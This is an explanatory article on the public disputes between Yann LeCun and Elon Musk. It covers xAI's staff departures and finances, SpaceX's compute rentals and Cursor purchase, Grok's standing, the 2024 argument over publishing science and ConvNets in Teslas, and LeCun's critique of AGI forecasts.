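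LeCun's phrase "has left, or was fired" is about as precise as the evidence allows. The clearest report of a dismissal concerns Nordeen, and Gizmodo repeated it in its article on LeCun. Kosic, Babuschkin and Yang seem to have left for their own reasons. Ba thanked Musk in a farewell post and promised to remain a friend of the team, but departing founders probably own shares in the company and so have good reason to be polite. Wallstreetcn's *All "Co-Founders" Resign, Musk "Completely Restructures" xAI* (2026) described the whole turnover as a purge, although its headline uses the word "Resign".

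Musk presented the departures as part of a planned reorganization. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that he told staff in February that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. This implies that he wanted at least a few of the people who left to go. On 12 March, the day of Zhang's announcement, he wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He added that Tesla had once gone through something similar.

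Musk and LeCun therefore agreed that xAI was in poor shape but disagreed about the cause. LeCun blamed the loss of the founders, while Musk's post suggests that the company already had faults before they left. The report about Ba gives Musk some support, because it suggests that managers were unhappy with the models before Ba resigned. But Musk was in charge throughout, so even on his own account much of the responsibility is his.

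The loss was serious in any case. Ba had co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's weights that became one of the most widely used in AI. Within two months, xAI lost both Wu, who led a team working on reasoning, and Kroiss, who led the team working on pretraining, the initial training on text. Nolan noted that high turnover was common at AI companies but that its scale at xAI was unusual. The Next Web went further and concluded that no amount of capital could rebuild a research culture after its creators had left. It compared xAI with Twitter and Tesla, which are not AI laboratories, so its conclusion is more a prediction than a finding.

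### Hiring

Besides the founders, about a dozen senior engineers had left by the middle of March, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Musk was also cutting jobs. LatestLY's *Ross Nordeen Exits xAI* reported staff cuts in the image generation and AI agent teams, and The American Bazaar (2026) linked the restructuring to xAI's integration into Musk's other businesses. So the smaller staff is poor evidence that xAI couldn't recruit people.

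xAI also recruited Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor in March. Musk said that he and a colleague were searching rejected job applications for promising candidates, and he apologized to the people xAI had turned away. The search could mean that better-known candidates were refusing to come, or, as Musk implied, that xAI had been bad at choosing among its applicants.

LeCun was talking about top AI researchers, for whom competition was fierce. The Next Web cited reports that Meta had offered packages of up to $300 million over four years to keep its best researchers. Two engineers from a software company show that Musk's reputation had not put off everyone with a good job elsewhere, but not that xAI could attract people at that level.

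SpaceX then bought Cursor outright. In April it obtained an option to acquire the company for $60 billion in shares, about twice investors' valuation of Cursor the previous November. According to SpaceX's prospectus, it would have owed Cursor $10 billion in fees if it had not gone ahead. SpaceX agreed to the purchase in the second quarter, and by the third it was citing Cursor as one of the main reasons for its growth in AI revenue.

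The purchase gave SpaceX a team that already knew how to make a successful coding product, which xAI had failed to do on its own. That fits LeCun's view that Musk could not simply hire the people he needed. But SpaceX was also paying for Cursor's customers and its records of how programmers work, which it planned to use to train Grok. Nobody can tell from the $60 billion price how much it would have cost to recruit a similar team. On the available evidence, xAI could still bring in capable engineers, but LeCun's narrower claim about leading researchers remains unproven.

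### Renting out Colossus

xAI built Colossus for Grok, but by the time of LeCun's interview SpaceX had signed two very large rental contracts. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Google followed on 5 June with $920 million a month for about 110,000, from October 2026 to June 2029. It told reporters that it needed "bridge capacity" because demand for its AI service for businesses was higher than expected, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*.

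SpaceX's AI segment had an operating loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which the coverage of LeCun's interview rounded to $2.5 billion. Google's rent at the full rate is $2.76 billion a quarter, more than that loss, but Google had not signed anything by the end of March, and the full rent did not start until October.

The rent is also revenue, not profit. SpaceX has to deduct electricity, maintenance, staff and the price of the chips, spread over the years it uses them. If it needed new chips for Google, the contract would add to all these costs. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, in the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), estimated that new capacity on this scale would cost several billion dollars, which SpaceX would have to spend before Google paid the full rate.

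Both customers can also leave early. From the start of 2027, either Google or SpaceX can end their contract with 90 days' notice. Google therefore committed to about six months of full rent, or $5.5 billion, out of $30.4 billion over 33 months. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Google and Anthropic together had committed to at most about $9 billion of the two contracts' apparent value of roughly $75 billion.

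#### The later results

The AI segment's finances improved quickly after the interview. In the second quarter, its revenue rose to $2.56 billion and its operating loss fell to $1.26 billion, about half the first-quarter loss. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the revenue.

In the third quarter, SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion, and the company as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, its first as a public company (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). The satellite internet segment contributed $2.37 billion of that profit. If SpaceX divides all its costs among its three segments, the AI and rocket segments together made about $0.42 billion. Rockets brought in only $1.77 billion of revenue, so their profit can't have offset an AI loss as large as the first quarter's. The AI segment was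 probably near break-even or in profit.

The figures don't show how much of this came from rent. SpaceX reported $538 million from advertising and put the other $7.02 billion under "solutions and infrastructure", a category broad enough to cover rentals, Grok subscriptions and Cursor. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), the company attributed the growth mainly to new cloud contracts, Cursor and wider use of Grok. A Reuters report, published by Utah's KSL as *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, concluded that SpaceX's AI revenue came mainly from rentals.

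An operating profit would not mean that SpaceX had recovered what it spent on data centers. It invested another $16.4 billion in its AI segment in the third quarter, more than twice the segment's revenue. Accountants spread that spending over several years, so most of it does not yet appear in the operating result.

#### Was renting the "only way"?

The best evidence for LeCun's explanation came out six days before he spoke. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, summarized a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of slow links and mismatched chips. Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow chip or link makes the other chips wait. A data center with this problem may be of little use for training Grok alongside the others, but it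 can still be useful to a customer who runs it separately.

Weak demand for Grok may have been another reason. The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* mentioned reports that people were using the chatbot less and described the rentals as an alternative to leaving chips idle. SpaceX's other AI revenue, including advertising on X, was also far too small to pay for Colossus, at only about $1 billion in the second quarter. LeCun's "only way" was an exaggeration, but in June renting was the only source of income large enough to offset much of the cost.

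Musk wrote on 28 May that SpaceX had asked for a short lease with Anthropic because it might want the computers back if capacity became scarce, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. He wrote this two weeks before the share sale, when he had an interest in reassuring investors that Grok would have enough computing power. The 90-day notice period supports his account, since it lets SpaceX reclaim the chips as well as letting Anthropic leave.

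By the autumn, however, SpaceX had agreed to rent Anthropic much more computing capacity. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported that Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion under the new terms, despite Musk's public criticism of Claude. Anthropic expected to have all the capacity in December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) pointed out that neither side can give notice before January 2027.

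These terms are hard to reconcile with Musk's suggestion that he might soon need the chips himself, or with LeCun's picture of a company trying to recover money it had already spent. SpaceX said in October that new contracts had increased the capacity it was preparing for outside customers. Whatever its original motive, SpaceX had turned renting into a business in its own right, since a company that only wanted its money back would have little reason to build more data centers for others.

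Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* had already argued that Anthropic's contract proved the data centers were valuable whichever company's models ran on them. By that argument, SpaceX could prosper by renting them out even if nobody wanted its chatbot, Grok. Reuters described the business as closer to a cloud provider's than an AI laboratory's.

LeCun could have made a stronger objection by connecting the rentals to his warning about a bubble. SpaceX's known tenants, Anthropic, Google and the smaller developer Reflection AI, all sell AI. The analyst Craig Moffett argued in October that businesses outside the technology sector would ultimately need to pay for AI to sustain the investment boom, and EconoTimes noted that SpaceX had not disclosed how much of its AI revenue came from those businesses. If investors stopped funding AI developers, some tenants might give notice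 just as SpaceX finished building for them. Google could more easily keep paying because it has other large businesses, but it can also leave.

### Grok at the frontier

SpaceX said in its prospectus that Grok had caught up with the leading models faster than any competitor. It based this on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions written by experts, and said Grok had matched the leading models on it within two years of its first release in November 2023. That would be impressive for a new company, but it was only one test, chosen by a company that was selling shares. The result also covers Grok's progress only up to late 2025, so it doesn't establish where Grok stood a year later.

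Programming was a clear weakness. In March Musk acknowledged that xAI's coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, according to The Next Web. Macrohard, a planned AI agent that would do office work on a computer, was reportedly paused after Pohlen left, though SpaceX still listed it as in development in June. Buying Cursor gave SpaceX a popular coding product but did not by itself make Grok a better model, because a coding tool can run on models from several companies.

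Evidence about how many people use Grok is thin and mixed. Techzine wrote in June that businesses had not widely adopted it, but in October SpaceX said greater adoption had contributed to its growth. Both could be true if use grew from a low level. Reuters wrote the same month that products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had so far overshadowed Grok.

Musk made the most direct comparison on 10 November, when he said that xAI's then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*). He had a commercial reason to say the opposite, so the admission is good evidence that Grok was behind. It doesn't show how large the gap was or whether it was the same for programming, science and everyday questions.

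Musk also predicted that the next major model, Grok 5, would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, or by about 10 February 2027. But this prediction serves his interests, since the promise of a better model helps to keep customers and investors. Grok 5 was already in training when SpaceX published its prospectus in June, so xAI had been working on it for at least five months when he made the forecast. Musk may have seen early results that outsiders had not, but he may also have underestimated how much work remained.

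His forecast is more precise than LeCun's because he named a rival model and a deadline, but he didn't name the tests that would decide whether he was right. Passing Opus 5.5 would not necessarily put Grok at the frontier, since Anthropic and OpenAI can release better models before February. LeCun was asking whether xAI could compete with those companies, so Grok should be compared with their newest models at that point.

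### What "failure" could mean

xAI failed completely at keeping its founding team. But LeCun used the founders' exit as a reason to expect worse models, and that claim needs separate evidence. xAI kept developing Grok after the last founder left, and its models still trailed. They had reportedly trailed when many of the founders were there too, so comparing the two periods doesn't show what effect losing them had.

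Losing money is a poor reason to single out xAI, since LeCun thought the rivals he rated above it were losing money too. Profit wouldn't prove that xAI had succeeded either, because Musk founded it to compete with OpenAI, and it could make a good profit from renting out computers while failing to compete.

LeCun's description of xAI as a failure has the firmest support if it means that xAI trails its rivals, because Musk conceded this in both March and November. But that describes the company's position at one moment. If the prospectus's account of Grok's early progress is accurate, xAI once closed a large gap quickly, although many of the people who helped it do so have since left.

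LeCun went further in his answer to CNBC, saying he did not think xAI could compete at the frontier at all. Grok 5 will be the next substantial test of that opinion. If it matches the best models available at its release, LeCun will have been wrong about what xAI could do without its founders. If it falls short, Musk will have missed another forecast, but xAI will still have the money and computers to try again.

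## May 2024: the xAI job advertisement and the argument over science

In May 2024, two years before he told CNBC that Musk would struggle to hire leading researchers, LeCun tried to discourage them from joining xAI. He answered a recruiting post from Musk with a mock advertisement about Musk as a boss. Within two days the quarrel had turned into an argument about whether unpublished work counts as science. The two men also disputed whether Tesla's cars still depended on convolutional networks, the design LeCun is best known for.

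### The exchange on X

xAI announced on Sunday 26 May 2024 that it had raised $6 billion. The next day, the Memorial Day holiday in the United States, Musk wrote "Join xAI if you believe in our mission of understanding the universe". He added that the mission required a "maximally rigorous pursuit of the truth", without regard to popularity or political correctness, as Fortune (2024) reported. He was responding to a post by Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's co-founders, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta's AI Chief publicly mocks Musk's xAI recruitment drive* (2024).

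LeCun, who was still Meta's chief AI scientist, copied the form of the advertisement. He wrote that people should join xAI if they could stand a boss who claimed that their problem would be solved next year ("no pressure") and that their work would kill everyone and had to stop or pause ("yay, vacation for 6 months!"). The six months referred to the pause in AI development that Musk had supported in 2023. Finally, LeCun wrote that Musk claimed to want the truth but spread conspiracy theories on his own platform.

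VentureBeat dated the parody 26 May, but the copy of the post embedded in Gizmodo's report (2024) is dated 27 May. The later date must be right, because LeCun was mocking words that Musk published on Monday 27 May. Newsio's *Meta AI chief LeCun slams Elon Musk over 'blatantly false' predictions* (2024) also misquotes the parody, including a line about "promises that can't be met" that does not appear in the post.

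Musk did not answer the parody directly, as Mezha.Media (2024) noted. LeCun then wrote that he liked Musk's cars, rockets, solar panels and satellite network but disliked his "vengeful politics", conspiracy theories and hype. He later told another user that he was a scientist, not a business or product person. Musk joined in, writing that LeCun was "just following orders". LeCun replied that Musk didn't seem to understand how research works.

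In an exchange on 27 May, Musk asked LeCun, "What 'science' have you done in the past 5 years?" LeCun answered, "Over 80 technical papers published since January 2022. What about you?" and linked to his list of publications on Google Scholar. Musk replied, "That's nothing, you're going soft. Try harder!" Business Insider and Tim Higgins of *The Wall Street Journal*, whose article EMEA Tribune (2024) republished, quote the three posts identically. LeCun later described the exchange as "holiday fun".

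Musk asked what LeCun had done lately, an insult implying that a famous scientist had stopped achieving anything. Gizmodo reported the sequence correctly in 2024, but its June 2026 article wrongly recalled that Musk had "basically" asked who LeCun was. "You're going soft" only makes sense as a taunt to someone with a reputation to lose, and "just following orders" implies that Musk knew who employed LeCun. Musk had also been following LeCun's account, which Newsio reported he unfollowed a week later.

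LeCun answered the question as Musk had put it. Eighty papers in 29 months is about one every eleven days, so he was plainly still involved in research. No one does the work for that many papers alone, though, and a commenter on a blog post about the fight joked that anyone with that many wrote none of them and runs a laboratory. The total also doesn't show whether any of the papers mattered.

Jeffrey Funk, a writer on technology and investment bubbles, thought LeCun should have named his advances instead of counting his papers. In *Musk and LeCun Have a Superficial Debate About Science* (Mind Matters, 2024), he gave the example of Katalin Karikó, who shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in medicine. In 2005, *Nature* rejected her main paper with Drew Weissman within 24 hours. *Science* and *Cell* also rejected it, and she had trouble getting funding because she published too little. Funk was right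 that counting papers would have undervalued her. Mentioning the ConvNet would have been a much better reply to Musk, whose company sold cars with neural networks in them, although it dated from the 1980s and Musk had asked about the past five years.

On Sunday 2 June 2024, LeCun posted a longer list of what he admired and disliked, adding that he owned two Teslas and objected to Musk's secrecy about new technology. Musk posted a meme mocking LeCun's posts that day, according to Entrepreneur. On Monday 3 June, when the two men were also arguing about the former government scientist Anthony Fauci, Musk wrote that LeCun had been "out of touch with AI for a long time". The date comes from Newsio's report; eWeek and The Next Web omitted it when they repeated the insult in June 2026. Newsio did not specify which of LeCun's posts Musk was answering, so it is unclear whether he meant LeCun's research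 or his opinions.

LeCun's parody and his CNBC interview both warned people about working for Musk. In 2024 he objected to what Musk said in public, and in 2026 to how Musk had treated people who had worked for him. The second objection is more relevant to someone considering a job, but LeCun could hardly have made it in May 2024, when xAI's founding team was still almost complete. The 2024 warning had no obvious effect. Higgins reported that one rival had complained of losing candidates to xAI because they were attracted by Musk's record of making companies valuable, and that Musk's attacks on liberal bias in other chatbots had drawn in some engineers who agreed with him.

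### Whether unpublished work is science

On Tuesday 28 May LeCun replied to Musk's question with a long post. Its main claim was "If you do research and don't publish, it's not Science". He ended by predicting that researchers who turn their work into a product without ever publishing it might die rich, but would be a bit bitter and "largely forgotten".

LeCun argued that publishing a method lets other researchers repeat it, find the mistakes and improve on it. In his view, a researcher who keeps a method inside a company may be right, but nobody outside can tell, and the next group has to start again. He added that "technological marvels" rest on years or decades of research shared in technical papers, and that progress would slow to a crawl without this sharing. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, supported him, writing that scientists who publish openly are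 the cornerstone of technological progress.

Others found the claim too narrow or snobbish. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defense company Anduril and once worked at Facebook, objected to its "extreme arrogance and elitism". The writer Colin Wright pointed out that plenty of science happens inside companies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought LeCun had confused publication, the currency of science, with science itself, which is discovery. He added that publishing something doesn't make it good science.

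The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder noticed that people were using "publish" in two senses. One is to put a paper in a scientific journal, which researchers usually need to do for their careers but which science doesn't require in principle. The other is to make a result public in any form, which she argued science cannot do without. The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons summarized her point in *Does Science Require Publication?* (2024) and then tried to explain why making results public matters so much.

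His answer began with the alchemists. They studied much of what chemists later studied and learned some of it, but they feared what their knowledge might do and wrote almost entirely in code, so each alchemist's progress was of little use to the next. Knowledge began to accumulate only when people wrote to one another as clearly as they could. On this view, publication is part of the definition of science because it helps explain why science has worked so well.

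Several people on X cited the Manhattan Project, in which American and allied physicists built the atomic bomb in secret, as obvious science that nobody published. The physicist accepted that it didn't count as science, since the Soviet Union had to repeat most of the work apart from what its spies stole. He then partly took this back. The project's scientists wrote reports for one another, so they could check and build on each other's results, and he allowed that science can happen within a closed community, only more slowly.

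That concession helps Musk's companies, perhaps more than the physicist intended. Engineers at Tesla or SpaceX also write things down for their colleagues, test them and correct them. If a secret wartime laboratory can do science internally, so can these companies. Andrew Oh-Willeke, a commenter on the blog, argued that scientists' work is already science before it is published, even if they hold back a finding to protect a trade secret, respect an embargo or avoid helping an enemy. The physicist replied that he was describing how a whole community behaves, and that the word "science" doesn't apply well to one person's act. This is a reasonable way to save his definition, but it means that LeCun's sentence about "you" wrongly applied the word to an individual.

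LeCun softened his position after these objections. He wrote that science advances when ideas collide and when people verify, analyze, reproduce and improve one another's work, and that research nobody publishes "*in some way*" will "likely have no impact". By adding "in some way", he adopted the looser of the two meanings Hossenfelder had distinguished. He also replaced his definition with a prediction about influence, which people can test against examples.

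The forecast is better than the original claim, but still too strong. Secret research can have an enormous effect through what it produces, as the bomb did, but it doesn't influence other researchers, at least until somebody leaks it or works it out again. LeCun had good reason to say that this slows everyone down, and Musk didn't answer that point in his replies. According to Higgins, Musk responded to the defense of research with a meme of the cartoon skunk Pepé Le Pew captioned "my honest reaction".

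Many readers took the line about being forgotten as a prediction about Musk and mocked it, since people will probably remember his rockets for a long time. LeCun's next example suggests that he was thinking at least partly of employees. Musk's one technical publication on Google Scholar was a 2019 paper about his brain-implant company Neuralink. It listed Musk as lead author and "Neuralink" as second author, without naming the scientists. LeCun wrote sarcastically that the scientists must be "super happy about that" and hoped they would not "die bitter and forgotten". This complaint is stronger than the one about Musk's legacy, because researchers who want another job need to show what they did.

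Both men were also recruiting. Higgins explained that Meta and Google had for years attracted academics by letting them keep publishing, and estimated that only a couple of hundred people might be able to handle some of the field's most pressing problems. In defining science, LeCun was therefore also describing what Meta offered, while Musk was offering speed and hard engineering problems. xAI was not entirely closed, since it had released the model behind Grok to the public in March 2024, though releasing a finished model is different from explaining how to build one.

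### Convolutional networks and Tesla's cars

LeCun wrote "Every single driving assistance system today uses ConvNets" to show that industry relied on published research. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta’s AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024) paraphrases Musk as replying that Tesla didn't use them much these days. LeCun asked how Tesla could possibly interpret camera images in real time without them.

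A ConvNet passes a filter, which is a small grid of numbers, over an image. In a simple example, the filter has three rows, each −1, 0, 1. The image also has three rows, each with six pixels of brightness 1, 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, so its left half is dark and its right half is bright. At each position, the program multiplies every filter number by the brightness of the pixel under it and adds up the results. With this filter, that means adding the three pixels under the right column and subtracting the three under the left column.

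| Pixels under the filter | Right column | Left column | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns 1 to 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Columns 2 to 4 | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 21 |
| Columns 3 to 5 | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 21 |
| Columns 4 to 6 | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 0 |

The output is 0, 21, 21, 0. It is high where the filter lies across the boundary between dark and bright, and zero where the image is uniform, so this filter detects vertical edges. If the boundary moves one pixel to the right, the response moves with it, and the output becomes 0, 0, 21, 21.

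The filter's nine numbers are its weights, and their number stays the same for a bigger picture. A layer that connected every pixel of a 1,280 by 960 image separately to every point of an equally large output would need about 1.5 trillion weights. Networks also shrink the picture as they go. They can move the filter two pixels at a time instead of one (a stride of two), or keep only the largest number in each small block of outputs (a form of pooling).

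The main alternative is the transformer, the design behind most LLMs. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and treats each patch much as an LLM treats a token. It uses self-attention to compare every patch with every other and learns which are relevant to each other. That lets it connect distant parts of a scene, such as a traffic light and the lane it controls, without passing information through many layers of small filters.

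The comparisons take much more computation as pictures get bigger. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 1,280 by 960 image has 4,800 patches and about 23 million pairs to compare. Doubling the height and width gives 19,200 patches and about 369 million pairs, sixteen times as many, while the work of applying a convolutional filter only quadruples. Some transformers avoid part of this computation by comparing only nearby patches. A car has several cameras and must process each new set of images in a fraction of a second.

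LeCun made this argument in a further post, which Mike Gold reproduced in his technical notes. He accepted that vision transformers were practical and said his own group used them, but thought them far too slow for real-time processing of high-resolution video. He recommended convolutions with stride or pooling at the low levels and self-attention at the higher levels, where the features represent whole objects. He was willing to bet that Tesla's software used a similar design. *Visual Transformers* (Wu, 2021) had already described a network of this kind, which begins with convolutional layers, groups the resulting features into a small number of tokens and uses a transformer to model the relationships between them.

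Tesla's disclosures support LeCun for the years before the argument. The company presented its driving software at its AI Day event in 2021, where, according to notes by pharath, Musk encouraged people interested in AI to consider joining. Deep Data Mining Learning's *Tesla Perception Stack & Its Research Lineage* describes a separate network for each of the car's eight cameras, built on a design called RegNet, with transformers working on the combined results. RegNet is a family of ConvNets introduced in a 2020 paper by researchers at FAIR, the laboratory LeCun had founded at Facebook, so Tesla's use of it also illustrates his case for publishing research.

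Whether Tesla still used such a network in May 2024 is harder to establish, because the company had changed its approach. Fortune (2025) described the earlier software as rules-based, with separate modules for perceiving the road, planning a route through it and controlling the car. In early 2024 Tesla moved to "end-to-end" software, in which neural networks learn to go from camera images to driving commands. But "end-to-end" describes how engineers train the system, not what kind of layers it has, so an end-to-end network can still begin with convolutions. AI Magazine (2025) later described the design as using a neural network to turn video from eight cameras into a single three-dimensional model of the surroundings, but did not specify the type of layer either.

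The two men may have disagreed less than they seemed to. Musk said Tesla didn't use ConvNets "much", which would be fair if the network began with a convolutional stage but transformers did most of the computation. LeCun was asking whether the software could work without that stage. He had reasons to doubt it, but without access to Tesla's code he couldn't know that his claim about "every single" system was true. Musk could have settled the matter by briefly explaining how the first layers processed the images, but the coverage includes no such explanation from him.

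### Gary Marcus keeps score

Marcus scored the fight while it was still going on. He is a longtime critic of LLMs who had argued with LeCun for years, so his score is a participant's view. He gave LeCun a point for saying that Musk was damaging his own legacy with politics, conspiracy theories and hype, then took it away for the line about dying bitter and forgotten. He gave LeCun another point, "charitably", for hinting that AI needed more basic science. Musk got one for seeing that products matter and that science happens outside journals, which made the final score 1–1.

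His comments were harsher than the score. He blamed LeCun for starting the fight without obvious provocation and thought LeCun should lose another point for it. He also criticized Musk for not asking the obvious follow-up question, whether any of the 80 papers were important. He said he couldn't think of an important recent one that others had independently confirmed. He wrote that both men's companies were mostly building bigger LLMs, and he doubted that either was making real progress.

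Marcus was generous to give Musk the point. In the posts the press quoted, Musk taunted LeCun about his output and posted jokes, while other people made most of the argument that companies do science. But Marcus did identify the weakness in LeCun's position at Meta. LeCun was defending open inquiry on behalf of a company that was spending heavily on the kind of model he had reservations about.

### "There are only engineers"

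On 29 July 2025, Musk objected to an xAI employee's use of the word "researchers". The employee, Aditya Gupta, had posted that the company was looking for "researchers and engineers" to help improve its models with user feedback. Musk replied that the distinction was a "thinly-masked way of describing a two-tier engineering system" and that xAI was deleting it that day. He added, "There are only engineers. 'Researcher' is a relic term from academia." Gupta then posted a correction, saying he was looking for "solid engineers" (NDTV, 2025).

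Musk also called "researcher" a pretentious, low-accountability term. He claimed that SpaceX did more meaningful and advanced research on rockets and satellites than all the university laboratories on Earth combined, and that it called the people doing this research engineers. He gave no measure for checking the comparison. His complaint about two tiers is easier to take seriously. If one group gets the credit for ideas while another makes them run, the second group has reason to resent it, and training a large AI model depends heavily on both groups.

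LeCun shared Musk's post on LinkedIn and disagreed. He wrote that a company that judges researchers and engineers by the same criteria runs "the risk of killing breakthrough innovation" (quoted in The Hans India's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk’s Plan to Merge Research*). Engineers aim to deliver products in the short term, while researchers look for new principles, which often takes years and may fail. Researchers therefore need a long horizon and little interference from product managers. A manager who expects a result every quarter will get small improvements, because researchers won't attempt anything that takes longer.

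LeCun cited as evidence Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC, which had operated as separate research laboratories. He had worked at Bell Labs, where he developed his ConvNet. However, the three are among the most successful corporate laboratories in history, so they don't show how often the same arrangement produced nothing. Bell Labs also belonged to a telephone company that faced little competition for decades and could afford to wait for results.

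In May 2026, three weeks before his CNBC interview, LeCun explained the distinction more carefully in a reply to the computer scientist François Fleuret. LeCun (2026) wrote that an engineer tries several solutions to a given problem and stops when one is good enough. He wrote that a scientist asks new questions, compares new solutions with one another and sometimes with old ones, and writes about the results, using sound methods because otherwise "peers will sneer". He added that both can be called researchers, that many people do both jobs and that "these are activities, not identities".

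This is closer to Musk's view than the 2025 exchange was. If many people do both, there is little reason to sort employees permanently into two classes by title. LeCun's remaining objection is about how managers evaluate the work, which Musk addressed in his posts about the title only by demanding accountability. NDTV's report doesn't make clear whether anything at xAI changed besides the wording of job advertisements. HR Grapevine had already described Babuschkin as a "member of technical staff" in 2024.

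The Hans India noted that OpenAI and Anthropic use that same title for both researchers and engineers because they consider the boundary between the jobs fluid. These are the two companies that LeCun ranked above xAI in June 2026, so sharing a title can't by itself explain why xAI fell behind. If LeCun answered that he was concerned with breakthroughs, and that building the best LLM isn't one, then abolishing "researcher" would be no more of a disadvantage to xAI in competing with those two companies than their own titles are to them.

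## Forecasts and self-driving cars: March 2024 to November 2026

Two months before the quarrel over xAI's job advertisement, Musk and LeCun argued about how soon AI would overtake people. LeCun rejected Musk's forecast, saying that no computer could learn to drive as quickly as a teenager. He made the same comparison in November 2026, after an AI model had helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. By then several of Musk's deadlines had passed, and there was enough evidence to test some of LeCun's claims about language models.

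### The forecasts of 2024

The exchange began with a clip from Joe Rogan's podcast in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil said that AI would match any person by 2029. Kurzweil first made this forecast in 1999 and told Rogan that people now thought it conservative, according to VCPost's *Elon Musk Says AI Will 'Probably' be Smarter Than 'All Humans Combined'* (2024). Musk reposted the clip and wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" and that by 2029 it would probably be smarter than all humans combined. CIOTechOutlook's *AI will be Smarter than any Individual Next year* (2024) quoted the post on 13 March 2024, so "next year" meant 2025. Lacort's *Elon Musk and Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Are Openly at War* wrongly gave Musk's target as 2024.

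LeCun quoted Musk's post and answered "No." If Musk were right, he wrote, there would be AI systems that could "teach themselves to drive a car in 20 hours of practice", as any 17-year-old can. He added that nobody had yet built a car that could reliably drive itself without help, even though "we (you)" had millions of hours of labeled data to train one. The "(you)" meant Tesla, which collects video from its customers' cars. Business Today's *Godfather of AI shuts down Elon Musk* (2024) printed the reply in full.

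Musk repeated the forecast on 8 April in an interview on X with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, understood him to mean that LLMs would pass human intelligence by the end of 2025. Musk also told Tangen that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive "next year, within two years" (quoted in HeraldLIVE, *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk*, 2024), a looser forecast that extends the deadline to April 2026.

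That same week LeCun said LLMs would never reach human-level intelligence, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024). An article republished by Today in the Markets reported that he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, was decades away.

### The 20-hours argument

LeCun reasoned that a system smarter than any human could learn whatever a human can, with no more practice. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. AI systems have had millions of hours of recorded driving and still cannot drive as well, so they must lack an ability teenagers have. LeCun has often made this comparison, including in a *Financial Times* interview that CoinGeek quoted and a talk that Columbia Engineering reported. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, he asked why systems that could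 pass the bar exam and win mathematical Olympiads could not teach themselves to drive, and concluded that the field was "missing something big". He said that with so much data, a system ought to be able to drive just by imitating people, but this had not happened.

Musk was predicting what AI would do in 2025, but LeCun replied with what it could not do in March 2024. His reply made the forecast look unlikely but did not rule it out, because AI can improve a lot in 21 months. To rule it out, LeCun also needed to show that the missing ability would take longer than that to develop.

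The figure of 20 hours leaves out most of what a teenager has learned before driving. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has spent about 99,000 hours by the age of 17 seeing, moving around and guessing what other people will do next. A million hours of driving data is 50,000 times as much as 20 hours, but only about ten times as much as 99,000. LeCun would probably accept this correction, since he thinks children build a world model by watching and that AI needs to do the same. Almost none of those 99,000 hours involve driving, though, and the teenager's ability to apply them to it is more impressive than learning in 20 hours.

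The comparison also holds self-driving cars to a higher standard than new drivers, who crash much more often than experienced ones. No company could run a taxi service with a teenager's accident record. A car that drives badly is also weak evidence about what the largest AI models can do, because its computer has to fit in the car and react in a fraction of a second, while the most capable models run in data centers.

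LeCun has linked the argument to what he calls the Moravec paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he explained that computers do well at chess and integrals but struggle with things people do every day, such as grasping an object. The paradox is a good reply to anyone who thinks a high exam score means that a system can do everything else. But by the same reasoning, a system's failure at driving is poor evidence that it is bad at mathematics, just as people who can't drive because of bad eyesight can be excellent mathematicians.

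Musk wrote "smarter than any single human" without limiting it to any field, so a skill that most adults can learn is a fair counterexample. But it has no bearing on whether AI can outdo the best people at mathematics or programming.

### Whether general intelligence exists

In December 2025, LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to the people who have it. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris, while he was still at Meta, in which he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" for this reason and said his group preferred the name Advanced Machine Intelligence.

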